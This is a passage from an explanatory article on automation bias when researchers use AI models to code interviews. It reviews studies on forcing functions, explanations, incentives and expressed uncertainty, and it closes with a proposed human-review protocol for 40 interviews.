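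When the team later revised a sample of the labels, they found the original ones mostly right but incomplete. Precision, the share of assigned labels that were right, was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels. Recall, the share of correct labels that had been assigned, was often around 0.5 and exceeded 0.8 only for "male" and "female". The model had caught some sentences that people overlooked, including the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which should have been labeled "vegetarian". So people working without a model also miss things, and its labels can fill some of the gaps even when added afterwards.

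However, the recall of 0.5 makes the annotators look worse than they were, because the team deliberately chose about twice as many sentences on which the model and the original labels disagreed as sentences on which they agreed. Suppose 100 sentences deserve a label and the annotators found 80 of them, 70 that the model also found and 10 that it missed. The model alone found 15, and neither found the last 5. If the sample includes all 25 sentences on which they disagree but only one in five of the other 75, it contains 40 sentences. The annotators found 24 of those, so their recall is 60% in the sample but 80% across all 100 sentences.

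The team had also changed its guidelines in the meantime, extending "adult" to cover professional, financial and civic responsibilities. An annotator who had correctly followed the old definition could now be counted as having missed those responsibilities.

*WhoSaidIt* has no comparison group that saw the labels early, so it can't show how much the late reveal protected people. The late reveal also saves no time, since a full reading takes as long as coding without a model. For its routine labelling, Duolingo has instead used a model since July 2025, with prompts based on the revised guidelines. The model does in about three hours what used to take annotators about two weeks.

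Seeing the model's codes after coding a passage can also lead a coder to undo a good first reading, as when the designer deleted her "background info" code because the model had left the passage unmarked. At Duolingo, a senior reviewer kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. A coder could likewise keep her own codes unless she finds clear evidence against them.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

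A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to choose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested replacements.

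Some people saw the suggestion at once. In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing it (they could then change their answer), wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | no suggestion |

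The AI's errors in this experiment were a little like missing labels. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so it left that ingredient off its list and suggested replacing another one. A careful participant could notice the omission by comparing the list with the photograph. Forcing helped people do this, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost by seeing the AI's suggestion. The task was also much easier than finding a missed passage, because the right answer was always on a menu of about ten ingredients.

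Across all the meals, forcing made no real difference. People must have done slightly worse on the meals that the AI got right (by about five percentage points, on a rough calculation), presumably because they rejected some good suggestions. A team whose model is rarely wrong could lose as much accuracy from forcing as it gains.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so deciding first was not measurably better than waiting. But each design had only a few dozen users, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

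Buçinca and colleagues emphasize that people disliked the designs that helped them most, but the ratings show a fairly mild dislike. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult. They also trusted and preferred the forcing designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. The added time would be more of a problem in coding, where a 30-second wait for each of 2,000 passages adds almost 17 hours.

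People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing steps than others did when they had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right. Both groups gained about equally at spotting the ingredient the AI had missed, so a team needn't reserve these steps for coders who enjoy effortful thinking.

None of the three designs asked people to argue against the AI, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) seems to summarize the experiment that way. In coding, asking people to do so could draw their attention to labels the AI missed. Before leaving each page, the coder would have to pick the unmarked passage that most deserves a code, or write that none does. She might start typing "none" without looking, so someone would have to check a few of those pages.

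### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An explanation can help a person catch an AI's mistake if checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea with mazes. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

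A drawn route reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Written directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than no explanation, probably because people had to trace each step themselves. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

Most interview passages are more like the small mazes. Reading the model's reason for choosing "forgetting" takes about as long as rereading the sentence about the letter on the fridge. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this is why explanations failed in some earlier experiments, including one with reading comprehension questions. An explanation might help more when a code depends on remarks many pages apart and the software highlights them.

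The mazes were also an unusually favorable test of explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible error, whereas a language model can give a sensible reason for a wrong label.

Explanations don't help coders find labels the software missed, because there is no label to explain. They could even draw a coder's attention to the marked passages and away from the rest of the page.

### Rewards, accountability and training

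Paying people more for correct answers can make them check more carefully. In another maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the pay was 50 cents. The much smaller bonus in the emissions experiment had no such effect.

A coding team that pays coders for every code will get a great many codes. It would be better to reward coders for missing few relevant passages, as measured by a blind check of the text they left unmarked.

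People are accountable when they expect to justify their work to someone. Accountability reduced automation bias among students in Skitka's flight simulations, but the evidence from professional pilots is less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also studied people who perceived themselves as accountable. Careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, so these comparisons don't show that a team leader can produce the same care by announcing that everyone is responsible.

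Most research on accountability concerns people who work with other people, as Wilkins points out in a thesis on accountability and automation, so applying it to coding with an AI model is partly guesswork. What the coder has to answer for probably matters. If the lead researcher goes through her labels with her each week, she has a reason to check them, but she has a reason to read the unmarked text only if somebody will look there too. A separate record of what she finds herself should also help if she is loafing.

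Training seems to help with wrong suggestions more than with missing ones. In Skitka's experiment with individuals and pairs, participants who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes followed fewer wrong instructions than the others, but missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. A lecture on automation bias teaches a coder what to do with a suspicious label, but it doesn't tell her which unmarked passages to reread. Showing her five relevant passages that the model missed in her own project might help more, because she would learn what its omissions look like.

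### What the software can tell coders

Software could also warn coders when the model is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a supposed AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For some participants, half the answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose these answers at random, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong.

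| | Right decisions when the AI was right | Right decisions when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person doubt on half its answers | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with general doubt on half its answers | 88.7% | 40.1% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, it helped people resist wrong answers without making them reject right ones, but they still did worse than people without AI when its answers were wrong. They were also less willing to use the system again. The effect of general doubt on overall accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

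The results give little sign that people trust a model's other answers more when it expresses doubt about some of them. When the model gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, people who had seen first-person doubt on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for those who had seen general doubt and 33.0% for those who never saw any doubt. Kim and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory.

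The wording of an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% on one that began with the neutral "I would answer it's", and 96% on one that began "I am certain it's". A label shown beside a passage without comment may also look more certain than it is.

Doubt about a label gives the coder a reason to check it, but it can't lead her to the passage about the man the receptionist laughed at, because that passage has no label. To help with omissions, the software would have to state which parts of the text the model processed, which codes it looked for, and that an unmarked passage may still be relevant. Neither of these experiments tested such statements.

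Some of this information would be easy to provide. ATLAS.ti's tool, for example, could list the short and repeated paragraphs it skips so that the coder can read them. This wouldn't require the model to estimate its own reliability. Other information is harder to word without misleading the coder. The message "searched 40 transcripts for 20 codes" is accurate, but a tired coder could take it to mean that nothing is left to find. A result from the team's own check would be more useful, such as "in the text you checked, the model missed 6 of 20 passages about transport".

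Zhou and colleagues propose that when a system's confidence stays below 50% for a group of responses, it should prompt coders to consider whether the codebook needs new codes. They haven't tested this. The prompt would alert coders to some omissions, but not to those where the model confidently gives a passage the wrong code or finds nothing in it to code.

They also advise teams to automate less when the model's work is hard to validate, and more when someone can easily check it against the text. They consider the coding of single comments easy to check. The labels the model gives are easy to check, but finding the ones it missed means reading everything else. By their own rule, a team whose study depends on rare remarks should automate less than one counting common complaints.

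Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically. After changes made in 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review). These duties will seldom cover ordinary coding of research interviews, although they might cover coding job interviews to rank the applicants.

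### A protocol for 40 interviews

The following plan combines several of the remedies and checks, but nobody has tested the combination. Suppose a team has 40 interviews about missed hospital appointments, with about 50 passages in each. The team consists of a main coder, a second coder and a lead researcher, who keeps the model's output. The lead shuffles the transcripts so that each quarter of the pile has a similar mix of patients, then numbers them in their new order.

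| Stage | Who reads what | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook | Both coders read transcripts 1–4 separately, then agree on codes and definitions | The team hasn't run the model yet |
| First reading | The main coder codes transcripts 5–40 in order, at most three a day | All the model's labels |
| Check for a decline | The second coder recodes four of the first nine (5–13) and four of the last nine (32–40), in random order | All existing codes, and which transcripts came early |
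| Reveal | The main coder reviews labels that only the model gave | Which of her own passages the model left unmarked |
| Search for omissions | The second coder recodes 200 random passages that have no code, mixed with 50 that do | All existing codes |

Before the first reading, the lead tells the main coder that the model will code the texts separately, that the team will keep her first reading as a separate record, and that the second coder will search a sample of the text she leaves unmarked. The main coder closes her email while she reads. The limit of three transcripts a day spreads the reading over at least twelve days, so she doesn't have to rush through the last ten in one sitting, though it won't prevent every lapse.

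The coder doesn't see the model's labels until she has coded all 36 transcripts. If she saw them after each one, she could learn from what the model found and apply it to the remaining transcripts, but she would also see it get one label after another right, which would build her trust in it.

**When to reread.** The two coders settle their disagreements about the eight recoded transcripts without knowing who marked what. Suppose they agree on 60 relevant passages in the early four and 60 in the late four, and the main coder had marked 51 of the early ones (85%) and 42 of the late ones (70%). This 15-point drop exceeds the ten-point limit the team set beforehand, so she codes the last nine transcripts again from a clean copy. She does this before seeing the model's codes, because afterwards nobody could tell which passages she had found herself.

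The ten-point limit is a judgment call. With samples of this size, a drop that large would happen by chance roughly one time in ten. If a transcript takes two hours, a false alarm means 18 hours of rereading. A team without that much time could set the limit at 15 points, but it would miss smaller declines.

The main coder might have 360 labels to review, ten per transcript. The lead adds 20 false labels, which look plausible but don't fit their definitions. The main coder knows the list contains false labels, but not which ones they are. If she accepts more than three of them, the second coder reviews every label she accepted. The lead removes the false labels before the analysis.

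The coder doesn't see which of her own passages the model left unmarked, so she can't delete a good code for that reason. But she also won't notice some of her own mistaken codes. The second coder's work will reveal a few of those.

If the reveal leads to a new code, such as "feels she does not matter", the team has to go back through all 40 transcripts for it. The model can search for likely passages, but one coder should also read five random transcripts looking only for that code. Otherwise the team would again see only the passages the model marked.

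For the last sample, the second coder reads 200 unmarked passages from the 28 transcripts she hasn't recoded, with about the same number from each quarter of the pile. Suppose those transcripts contain 1,400 passages, 420 of them now coded. If she finds 8 relevant passages among the 200, about 39 of the 980 unmarked passages are probably relevant, and recall is about 91%. If most of the 8 come from one group of patients or one part of the pile, someone should reread those transcripts. If more than 10 of the 200 are relevant, the team should plan a second full reading, at least for the codes that matter most to its conclusions.

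The whole plan takes about 115 hours, assuming two hours per transcript and a minute per label or single passage, and excluding meetings and any rereading. That is longer than the 80 hours one person would need to code all 40 transcripts, but the plan uses the model to find more.

A team that needs to save time could have the main coder read 24 transcripts in full, including the four used for the codebook, and let the model code the other 16. The fully read transcripts would show which codes the model tends to miss. The main coder would then review the model's labels in the other 16, and the second coder would recode 200 unmarked passages from them. This takes about 63 hours. Some remarks in those 16 will go unread by any person, so the published paper should state that people read 24 of the 40 interviews in full.
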